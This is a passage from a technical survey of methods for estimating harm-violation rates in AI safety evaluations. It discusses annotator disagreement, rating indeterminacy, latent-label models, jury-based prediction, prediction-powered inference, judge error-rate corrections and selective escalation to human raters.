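| Countries | US | US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60–70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Expert safety labels | All conversations | None |

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, formed by combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They later dropped 19 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 people, 49 of them from Generation Z, so a simple average of their ratings gives young adults a lot of weight. The quality check also affects whose views the ratings represent, since a rater who marks everything safe may be careless or just very tolerant.

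Of the 36,400 remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The ranking of racial and ethnic groups by internal agreement depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters most often chose their group's most popular answer. Both can be true because reliability measures usually correct for agreement expected by chance. If 90% of a group called every conversation safe, its members would usually agree, but their ratings could not be used to tell which conversations were worse.

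The largest difference that Aroyo and colleagues report is between the crowd and the in-house experts who wrote the guidelines for such ratings. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A judge model that reproduced every crowd majority label would therefore understate the experts' rate of unsafe replies by 26 percentage points. The ratings alone can't show whether the experts noticed problems that the crowd missed or applied a stricter standard.

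DICES is better suited to comparing groups across many conversations than to estimating a group's view of one. It has only 22 Latine raters, so if a conversation splits that group 60/40, the measured share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averages over all 350 conversations vary less but still depend on who those 22 people are. If individuals' rates typically differ from their group's by 20 points, two groups of 22 would typically differ by 6 points through chance alone, however many conversations they rated.

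The overall ratings also depend on how each rater's answers were combined. Raters answered separate questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe for that rater. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to 1% of questions would mark 15% of safe conversations unsafe if there were 16 questions, and 21% if there were 24. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more work.

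Researchers have since used DICES to test predicted distributions. In a 2026 safety experiment, Kohli trained models on the rating shares in DICES-990. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's responses, turns the same conversations into 27,748 questions with an average of 72 human responses each. It groups raters by country, age, gender and education, so a tester can ask a model to predict one group's distribution.

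One of the questions the model answers is whether the reply is unsafe overall "for any reason". The DICES raters instead answered two dozen specific questions, and the combination rule turned those answers into an overall one. Going through the specific questions may lead a rater to notice more problems, so a model could accurately predict how people would answer the single question and still appear biased.

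### When an annotator finds both labels defensible

Even with a fixed population and question, a single label may leave out part of an annotator's judgment. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but the form accepts only one, a format they call forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every answer they consider reasonable. For a harm rubric, the possible sets are "harmful" alone, "not harmful" alone, and both.

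Their model of how a response set becomes a forced choice has two steps. Lapses of attention first change some people's sets, and each person then picks one label from their set. In matrix form,

O = F(Eθ),

where θ gives the share of annotators who hold each response set, E the probabilities of lapses, F the probabilities of picking each label from each set, and O the resulting shares of forced choices. Ignoring lapses, the yes-or-no case reduces to

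p = θ_H + f θ_B,

where θ_H is the share who accept only "harmful", θ_B is the share who accept both labels, and f is the fraction of the second group who pick "harmful" when they have to choose.

Suppose 30% of annotators accept only "harmful" for the scam response, 20% accept only "not harmful" and 50% accept both. If 60% of those who accept both pick "harmful", p is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60. Adding "when in doubt, choose harmful" to the rubric would raise p to 0.80, and the opposite instruction would lower it to 0.30, without changing anyone's view of the response. p would also be 0.60 if 60% accepted only "harmful", 40% accepted only "not harmful" and nobody accepted both. Infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same forced choices.

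This ambiguity can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge model:

| | Only "harmful" | Only "not harmful" | Both | Forced choice of "harmful" | "Harmful" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Judge A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Judge B has the same response sets as the annotators but always chooses "harmful" when in doubt. Judge A looks perfect on forced choices, while judge B is 20 points too high. But if the evaluator wants to block any response that at least 70% of annotators could reasonably call harmful, only judge B makes the right decision.

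Converting one format to the other requires one more number, β, the share of people choosing "not harmful" who would also have accepted "harmful". If p is the share choosing "harmful", the share whose response set includes "harmful" is p + β(1 − p). In the example, β is 0.5, so this share is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.80.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, including language inference, summary quality and toxicity. They asked commercial language models each question in both formats, ten times per item. The models resolved doubt very differently. For summary fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

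The researchers then picked the best judge model by each of several agreement measures and tested how well it filtered outputs and estimated how common a property was. Both tasks used a cutoff on the response-set share. In the published version, with nine judge models, models selected by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier experiment on toxicity alone, with five judge models, the figure was 34%.

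In the summary fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on the KL divergence with the judge model's distribution first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the bias. On one language inference task, though, the same model scored best on both Cohen's kappa and the bias measure. The best forced-choice measure overall was the KL divergence with the human distribution first, as in the earlier formula for comparing p with q. It did nearly as well as the response-set measure until β for the human raters reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

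The human side of this experiment was partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of β values for people, based on those they had measured in the models. The results show that the problem can be serious, but not how often human annotators find both labels reasonable. The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set picks a label in the same way, but a cautious annotator who is unsure probably picks "harmful" more often than a tolerant one.

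The 31% also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who defines the violation rate as the average of p under forced choice should prefer judge A, because it predicts those choices exactly. The response-set measure is better for decisions about what people could reasonably consider harmful.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the ambiguity where possible by telling raters how to resolve doubt or by adding a clearly defined "maybe". The definition matters because "unsure" in DICES could mean either that both answers are reasonable or that the rater doesn't know. Where forced choices already exist, evaluators can collect both formats for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to estimate the conversion between them and select judge models almost as well as with complete response sets.

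### A vote share is not the chance that instructions work

Response sets record opinions, but some questions in a harm rubric are about facts. Whether a protocol would produce a working toxin depends on chemistry, not on how many annotators believe it would. If 30% of annotators say the protocol would work, the chance that it would is not necessarily 30%. It could be close to zero if technical vocabulary fooled those annotators, or close to one if they were the only chemists on the panel.

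Remedies that work for differences of opinion do not help with questions that require expertise, which is a serious problem for predicted distributions. More labels from annotators without relevant training, such as the non-biologists who labelled FAR.AI's biology responses, would make p more precise without showing whether the instructions work. One expert may be right against four other people, and averaging the five labels counts the expert's knowledge as a minority opinion.

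The evaluator needs the probability of the fact given who said what. Let μ be the share of similar responses whose instructions work, and let π_r be the probability that annotator r gives a particular label when they do or do not work. If the annotators err independently, Bayes' rule gives

P(works | labels) = μ ∏ π_r(y_r | works) / [μ ∏ π_r(y_r | works) + (1 − μ) ∏ π_r(y_r | fails)].

Suppose a panel has one chemist and four people without chemistry training, and 20% of similar responses contain working instructions. The chemist flags 95% of the working instructions and 2% of the failing ones. Each of the others flags 30% of the working instructions and 5% of the failing ones. If exactly one person says "harmful", the vote share is 0.2 regardless of who it is. But the probability that the instructions work is 78% if that person is the chemist and 3% if it is one of the others.

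### Inferring a hidden correct label

Evaluators rarely know annotators' error rates, but Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method estimates them from the labels alone. It first treats the majority label on each response as correct and counts how often each annotator labels a harmless response harmful, or the reverse. It uses those rates to calculate the probability that each response is harmful, recalculates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A "harmful" label from a strict annotator then counts for less than one from a lenient annotator.

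*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to scoring AI systems. It calculates credit for each response from the probabilities of all the labels, rather than choosing the most likely label. If a wrong answer gets 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1, an answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for those labels gets 0.65. A system's score is its average credit. In harm grading, this score is the average probability of a violation, so it avoids rounding ambiguous responses to 0 or 1.

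In simulations where the true labels were known, the Dawid–Skene method recovered them most accurately, followed by STABLEVAL and then majority voting. STABLEVAL focuses mainly on ranking stability, meaning how little the ranking of systems changes when it is based on only some of the annotators.

STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking and majority voting the least stable on MT-Bench, where 65 people compared answers from six models and pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time. All three methods gave the same ranking of the two systems on ratings of abuse in conversations, where annotators were unanimous 78% of the time. STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the others on a small set of medical summaries. Stability is limited evidence of accuracy, because a method can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

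Either method may still reject the lone chemist's correct label. Both start from the majority vote and assume that annotators err independently once the correct label is fixed. If the other four annotators lack the same knowledge and miss the same harmful protocols, the method may label those protocols harmless and count the chemist's correct warnings as false alarms. Bonagiri and colleagues list shared biases and small panels among the method's limits. An evaluator can reduce the problem by including responses whose labels specialists have independently verified and using them to estimate each annotator's error rates.

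There may also be no hidden correct label to find. Ten annotators might all understand a set of jokes about a religion, yet six consider every joke harmful and four consider none harmful. A model of annotator error can fit this pattern by treating the jokes as harmful and the four as people who miss that kind of harm. It would then assign each joke a probability of being harmful near 1, although p is 0.6. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that misapplying such a model could hide genuine minority views.

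*Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from a related task, predicting how people label social media posts. It compares a neural network trained on the observed label shares with the same network trained on labels inferred with the Dawid–Skene method. The network trained on inferred labels predicted the distribution less accurately on three of five datasets and slightly more accurately on the other two. On Reddit posts labelled for emotion, the KL divergence was 3.25 with inferred labels and 2.01 with observed shares.

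Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that the method did badly because it treats disagreement as poor annotation. They also note that these datasets have few labels from each annotator on each kind of post, which makes error rates hard to estimate. Sparse data probably explains part of the result, because the inferred labels did worst overall even at predicting the most common label, the task they are designed for.

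### Splitting the rubric into facts and judgments

An evaluator can use both approaches if the rubric separates factual questions from evaluative ones. Specialists, tests or a model of annotator error can estimate the probability of the relevant fact. Annotators then receive the factual answer and decide whether the response violates the rubric. If w is the probability that the fact is true,

q = w × P("harmful" | true) + (1 − w) × P("harmful" | false),

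where the two conditional probabilities are shares of the annotators.

The scam response is a simple test case because the dispute over whether its details are usable is mostly factual. Suppose a fraud investigator estimates an 80% chance that the details would help a beginner more than a ten-minute search would. Suppose also that 90% of annotators label the response "harmful" when told that the details would help this much, and 15% do when told that they wouldn't. Weighting these shares by the investigator's estimate gives q = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.60 from the original panel.

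The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. If someone runs the search and finds nothing useful, q rises to 0.90. The remaining 10% of annotators know the facts and still disagree, so further research into the scam would not persuade them.

However, the separation isn't complete. Someone had to choose ten minutes as the length of the search and a beginner as the person to imagine. If the investigator finds one detail in a newspaper and the other only in a specialist journal, annotators may split again over whether half the help is enough, even if they agree on every fact. The evaluator can settle this by setting a threshold in the rubric, or leave it open and report the share of annotators who gave each answer.

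The method works best for responses like the toxin protocol, where the facts nearly determine the label. It is less useful for the mental-health replies that psychiatrists disagreed about, because their clinical outlooks affected which outcomes they considered important, and because a reply's effect on a patient is hard to observe.

Splitting the rubric also changes which labels can fairly test q. The new q predicts the labels of annotators who have the investigator's findings, so testing it against labels from people without them would make an accurate prediction look biased, by 15 points in this example.

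### Choosing whose labels count

Even for the evaluative question, evaluators still have to choose whose labels to predict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a prediction such as "60% of annotators will call this comment toxic" is a poor basis for a decision because it doesn't show who disagrees or why. The paper's system makes the user choose a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black, and predicts how that jury would label each comment.

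The system predicts how individual annotators would label a comment. It learns from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people. A language model represents the text, and a second component, of a kind used to recommend films, combines that representation with what the system has learned about each annotator and their groups. The system then draws many juries of annotators that match the user's description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

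A system that predicts each person's rating was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that gives one answer for everybody. It also predicted each comment's average rating more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxicity. Their juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. These choices changed the classification of 14% of comments. The 14% includes changes in both directions, so the effect on an overall rate of toxicity could be much smaller. Still, the result shows that recruiting whoever is available produces a different classifier from the one moderators choose when they can see the options.

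In a harm evaluation, jury seats act like the population weights w_g. An evaluator could allocate seats to match a service's users or give more seats to people whom a response targets. The system can also vary the jury by topic and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. If changing one seat would reverse it, the label depends heavily on the choice of jury.

An evaluator who wants a violation rate should average the jurors' predicted labels, because counting the juries' verdicts would bring back most of the rounding error of a majority vote.

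An explicit choice of jury can still be unfair. A developer could try several juries and report the one that gives its model the lowest violation rate, so evaluators should fix the jury's composition before they see any results, or publish the rates for several juries. Gordon and colleagues make the person building the classifier responsible for this decision, although in their example a community agrees on its jury.

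The jurors' labels are also predictions. Taking the median over many juries protects against bad predictions for a few people but not against an error that affects a whole group. The system has the least data on small groups, and moderators may want to give those groups the most seats. An average error of 0.62 on a five-point scale is large enough to hide a group-wide error. Before relying on a jury that gives four seats to disabled people, an evaluator should have disabled annotators label a random sample of the responses and run the residual test on their labels alone.

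## Combining predictions with a small sample of human labels

A biased judge model can still help estimate a violation rate. If annotators label a random sample of the responses, the evaluator can measure the model's bias on that sample and subtract it from the model's estimate. This usually takes fewer labels than estimating the rate from human labels alone, although the reduction is often modest.

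### Prediction-powered inference

The basic method, prediction-powered inference, adds two averages:

corrected rate = average of q over all responses + average of (y − q) over the labelled responses,

where y is an annotator's label, 1 or 0. Take the judge model that predicts 0.50 for the ambiguous group in the invented evaluation of 1,000 responses. Its average q is 20.4%, and the true violation rate is 18.4%. Suppose 200 annotators each label one randomly chosen response, and 36 of them (18.0%) say "harmful". If q averages 20.5% on those 200 responses, the average residual is −2.5 points and the corrected rate is 17.9%.

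As in the residual test, the expected average residual is the average of p − q over all responses. Adding the average of q therefore gives the average of p, however wrong the predictions are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a judge model's verdicts with samples of any size, and the same algebra works for probabilities. The estimate is unbiased for the population the annotators come from.

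The quality of q affects only the precision. With n labels, the standard error is the square root of Var(y − q)/n. In the example, the variance of y − q is 0.072, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points with 200 labels. The variance of the labels is 0.150, so the human labels alone would give 2.7 points. Prediction-powered inference reaches 2.7 points with about 96 labels. These standard errors are for the rate among these 1,000 responses and ignore the finite-population correction. For the rate across all prompts of this kind, the standard error with 200 labels is 2.1 points.

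Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A judge model with reversed predictions, giving a q of 0.98 to refusals and 0.10 to plain violations, would still produce an unbiased rate, but with a standard error of 4.4 points. A tuned version of the method prevents this by multiplying q by a number λ in both averages. A λ of 1 gives the original formula, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ in the example is 0.93, which barely changes the standard error. The estimate is exactly unbiased only if the evaluator chooses λ without using the same labels, though the bias from reusing them is small in large samples.

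The labelled responses must be a random sample because the method applies their average error to all the others. If annotators labelled only the 300 responses with a q of at least 0.50, the expected residual would be −6.7 points and the corrected rate 13.7%. Evaluators also shouldn't use early results to choose which responses to label next unless the method allows for it. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier labels don't influence that choice, although some recent extensions drop this assumption.

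Well-defended models are a harder case. If the violation rate is 1%, a random sample of 200 labels has a 13% chance of containing no "harmful" label. The corrected rate is then close to zero, and the usual formula gives a misleadingly narrow interval.

### Correcting verdicts by their error rates

If a judge model gives only verdicts, the evaluator can estimate how often it flags harmful and harmless responses and work backwards. Let v be the share of responses it flags, s the share of harmful responses it flags, and f the share of harmless ones. Then

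corrected rate = (v − f) / (s − f).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests, can also correct for a grader's errors. FAR.AI's grader flagged 76.4% of violations and 2.3% of harmless responses in its validation sample. If it flagged 24.5% of a new model's responses, the corrected violation rate would be (0.245 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or 30%.

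Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval for this estimate that includes the uncertainty in s and f. They assume that annotators agree or that some protocol has settled their disagreements. The corrected rate depends on the protocol. Suppose a judge model flags the 30% of responses in the invented evaluation that are ambiguous or plain violations. Using majority labels to estimate s and f gives a corrected rate of 10.0%, while using one random annotator's label per response gives 18.4%.

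The division by s − f also magnifies sampling noise. These are the standard errors for that judge model with 200 random labels, compared with those for q:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.7 |
| Verdicts corrected by error rates | 3.2 |
| Verdicts with prediction-powered inference | 2.6 |
| Verdicts with tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.1 |
| q with prediction-powered inference | 1.9 |

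Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the lower variance of the two corrections in large samples. Lee and colleagues also compared their method with using human labels alone, on a related task in which people choose the better of two chatbot responses. None of the seven judge models was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the one from human labels alone, but one model was accurate enough on another preference benchmark.

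Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it can reuse an old labelled set. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains unbiased when the share of harmful responses changes, as long as s and f stay the same.

Ambiguous responses make that condition unlikely to hold. In the example, individual annotators' labels give an s of 0.92 and an f of 0.16, and f is that high mainly because the judge model flags ambiguous responses that many annotators consider harmless. Suppose a safer model produces 980 refusals and 20 ambiguous responses. The same judge model flags 2% of these 1,000 responses, and correcting with the earlier s and f gives a rate of −18%, when the true rate is 2.8%. The error arises because the safer model produces far fewer ambiguous responses for the judge model to flag.

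Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data from a related task, grading exam answers. On biology questions, one judge model's s − f was 0.18 for answers from one model and 0.53 for answers from another. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confidence interval that favoured the less accurate model. An evaluator comparing models should therefore collect human labels for a sample of each model's responses.

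### Constraining the error rates

Estimates of s and f are very noisy when annotators have labelled only a few violations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes stabilizing them by restricting s and f to 75% credible intervals computed from the human-labelled sample. For example, if the judge model flagged eight of the ten responses that annotators called harmful, s would have to lie between 0.60 and 0.88. The method then finds the violation rate, and the values of s and f within these intervals, that together best explain both the human labels and the judge model's verdicts.

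The restriction reduces variance but can introduce bias if the true error rates fall outside the ranges. For models that rarely violate, an error in f distorts the estimate more than an error in s, because f applies to nearly every response.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on SafeRLHF by estimating how often a small language model gave unsafe responses, a task very close to harm grading. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, including tuned prediction-powered inference. A version that grouped responses by the judge model's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The typical error fell by about 5% and 16%, respectively.

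The method's theory covers only fixed values of s and f, not ranges computed from the same labels. An evaluator who needs a guarantee against bias should still use prediction-powered inference. The constrained method is worth considering when there are too few labels for a precise estimate.

### Modelling the gap with Bridge

Bridge, the statistical model in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, works on individual predictions instead of the overall rate. It assumes that a judge model's score is a rescaled version of the human score plus adjustments for features of the response. For a yes-or-no label, the corrected prediction is

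log-odds of p = (log-odds of q − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β − α,

where the x's are features such as length, each γ is the size of the gap associated with a feature, and β and α correct the judge model's confidence and overall level. The evaluator fits these numbers to human labels by logistic regression. In harm grading, one feature might be whether the response opens with a refusal. If the judge model gives such responses too low a q even when they go on to help, the fitted γ would be negative and the correction would raise q.

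The tests used two related tasks, rating responses against a rubric and choosing the better of two, with six judge models and 20 to 320 human labels. Even without features, Bridge did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression.

When the analysis included features of the responses, all six judge models rated longer responses lower than people did, contrary to the common belief that judge models favour length. People also gave more credit for creativity than the judge models did when choosing between chatbot responses. These are associations, so they don't show that length caused the gap.

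Bridge doesn't guarantee an unbiased rate, because the assumed relationship may be wrong or an important feature may be missing. The evaluator can combine the two methods by fitting Bridge on some of the labelled responses and applying prediction-powered inference with the others.

### How many labels a judge model can save

Better predictions reduce the number of labels an evaluator needs, but only up to a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that using a judge model is worth at most multiplying the number of human labels by

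1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge model's scores. Unlimited judge-model grades cannot raise this factor. In the invented evaluation, even a q that always equalled p would give a factor of only 2.1, because it can't predict which annotator will label an ambiguous response.

Their main result, presented at ICLR 2025, is that a judge model no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2, saving half of them. In a safety evaluation, this limit applies when the judge model agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a safe response.

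This condition is easy to meet with a well-defended model. If 1% of responses violate the rubric, the limit applies to any judge model that agrees with annotators at most 99% of the time. With the error rates above, FAR.AI's grader would agree 97.5% of the time and save only about 18% of the labels. If 30% of responses violate the rubric, the same grader's agreement rate would exceed the 70% of responses that are safe, so the limit would not apply, and the grader would save about 62% of the labels.

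The limit also assumes that evaluators choose responses uniformly at random and use an unbiased correction, which excludes the constrained method of Shen and colleagues. For verdicts, the proof covers every unbiased correction that uses only the labels and the judge model's scores. For probabilities, it covers only prediction-powered inference and requires a similar condition on accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, using models from 2023 and 2024. With verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when strong judge models graded a much weaker model, and it was often well below 2. Using probabilities consistently saved more labels than using verdicts. Larger savings are possible when judging a response is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Recognising a flat refusal is easy, but deciding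 whether a chemical protocol would work may not be.

### Selective evaluation

Instead of correcting the average, an evaluator can accept the judge model's verdict only when the model is confident and send the other responses to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose the confidence cutoff so that the accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

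The evaluator starts with a strict cutoff and counts how often the judge model disagrees with human labels on a calibration set. Suppose 200 responses pass the cutoff and the judge model disagrees with the human majority on 12 of them. The observed error is 6%, and its 90% upper confidence bound is just under 9%, so the cutoff meets a 10% limit. The evaluator keeps lowering the cutoff until the upper bound exceeds the limit, then uses the last cutoff that met it. The resulting cutoff has at least a 90% chance of meeting the limit on new responses of the same kind.

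The share of responses that pass depends on how well the confidence score predicts agreement. Jung and colleagues compute this score with "simulated annotators". They prompt the judge model up to five times, each time with a few examples of one person's past choices, and average the label probabilities. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The error still fell to 0.113 when they gave the examples random labels, so most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

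All the tests were on preference judgments. In a second set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. The target was then set at 85% agreement, and cheaper models judged first and passed uncertain cases up to GPT-4-turbo. Together, the models judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. Stricter targets leave many more cases for people to judge. The review version of *Trust or Escalate* reports that, on a set of summaries, the models judged 96.0% of cases with a target of 70% but only 28.9% with a target of 95%.

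Annotators also disagreed more on the cases where the models abstained. The majority label received an average of 82% of the votes in those cases, compared with 90% where the models gave a verdict.

In harm grading, the guarantee of agreement with human labels can hold even when a judge model misses every violation. If 1% of responses are violations, a model that labels everything "not harmful" has 99% agreement. Evaluators should therefore set separate limits for missed violations and false alarms. The guarantee also treats a three-to-two split between annotators as a clear answer. The same caution applies to *SCOPE* (2026), a later method that limits the overall error rate among accepted preference judgments.

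Before sending a response to a person, the evaluator should consider why the judge model is uncertain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge model searches the web for evidence and grades the answer again. A person sees only the cases that remain uncertain. The method targets factual questions, so it could help with a disputed protocol but not with a disagreement about values.

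The judge model's stated confidence is a poor basis for this choice. In one experiment in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, a judge model predicted the results of rolling weighted dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no information, and 15 when they were detailed enough for nearly perfect predictions.

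### Labelling uncertain responses without biasing the rate

Selective evaluation can bias a violation rate even if the accepted verdicts are very accurate. If the evaluator in the running example leaves out the 200 ambiguous responses, the other 800 contain 100 plain violations, so the measured rate is 12.5% instead of 18.4%. Dorner and colleagues warn that abstention can bias evaluations when it is related to how well the evaluated model performs.

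Using human labels for the uncertain responses and verdicts for the others works better, but nobody checks the confident verdicts. In the original evaluation, this method gives an estimate of 18.0%, since the errors on refusals and plain violations nearly cancel. For the safer model with 980 refusals and 20 ambiguous responses, the estimate is 0.8% instead of 2.8%, because the method ignores the 2% of annotators who would label a refusal "harmful". The evaluator also can't use labels from the uncertain group to correct all the predictions. The average residual in that group is −10 points, and applying it to every response would reduce the original estimate from 20.4% to 10.4%.

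Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, solve this by giving every response some chance of being labelled, with a higher chance for uncertain ones. If π is the probability of labelling a response, the estimate is

average over all responses of [q + (y − q)/π if labelled, or q if not].

A response with a π of 0.10 has a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, and its residual is multiplied by ten if it is labelled. The two effects cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased. Prediction-powered inference is the special case in which every response has the same π.

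If the evaluator labels 10% of the refusals, 50% of the ambiguous responses and 30% of the plain violations, again about 200 in total, the standard error falls from 1.9 to 1.6 points. Without the weights, the same labels would give an expected rate of 15.4%.

When an output has a very small probability π of being sampled for human labeling, its label can shift the estimated rate a lot. If a refusal has a π of 0.01 and the annotator labels it "harmful", that one label adds 9.8 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that poor uncertainty scores and extreme probabilities can make uncertainty-based sampling noisier than uniform sampling. Evaluators can avoid the worst cases by setting a minimum π, such as 0.05.

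Extra labels on a response that splits annotators evenly do little to improve an accurate q, but they make the estimate of the violation rate more precise, because single labels vary most on such responses.

### What an evaluation report should state

A reader needs enough information to tell what the violation rate measures and how far the judge model's bias could have affected it. For the example with 200 uniformly sampled labels, a report could include the following:

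| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the United States; 200 annotators |
| Rubric | Full text, including what to choose when in doubt |
| Sampling and labels | 200 of 1,000 responses, drawn uniformly at random; one label each |
| Raw rate | 20.4%, the average of q |
| Corrected rate | 17.9%, by prediction-powered inference |
| 95% interval | 14% to 22%, for these 1,000 responses |
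| Overall bias of q | 2.5 points too high (interval from −1 to 6) |
| Bias where q is 0.50 | 14 points too high (interval from −1 to 28) |

The last row assumes that 16 of the 44 labelled responses in that group received a "harmful" label. Its interval is wide because 44 responses is a small sample. A sample large enough to correct the overall rate may be far too small to measure bias within a group. The report should give the same figures for each harm category and language, with the number of labels used to calculate them.

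If the report compares models, it should give a separate correction for each one. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge model's error rates for each evaluated model, with confidence intervals. If some responses were more likely than others to be labelled, the report should state the labelling probabilities, since readers need them to reproduce the corrected rate.
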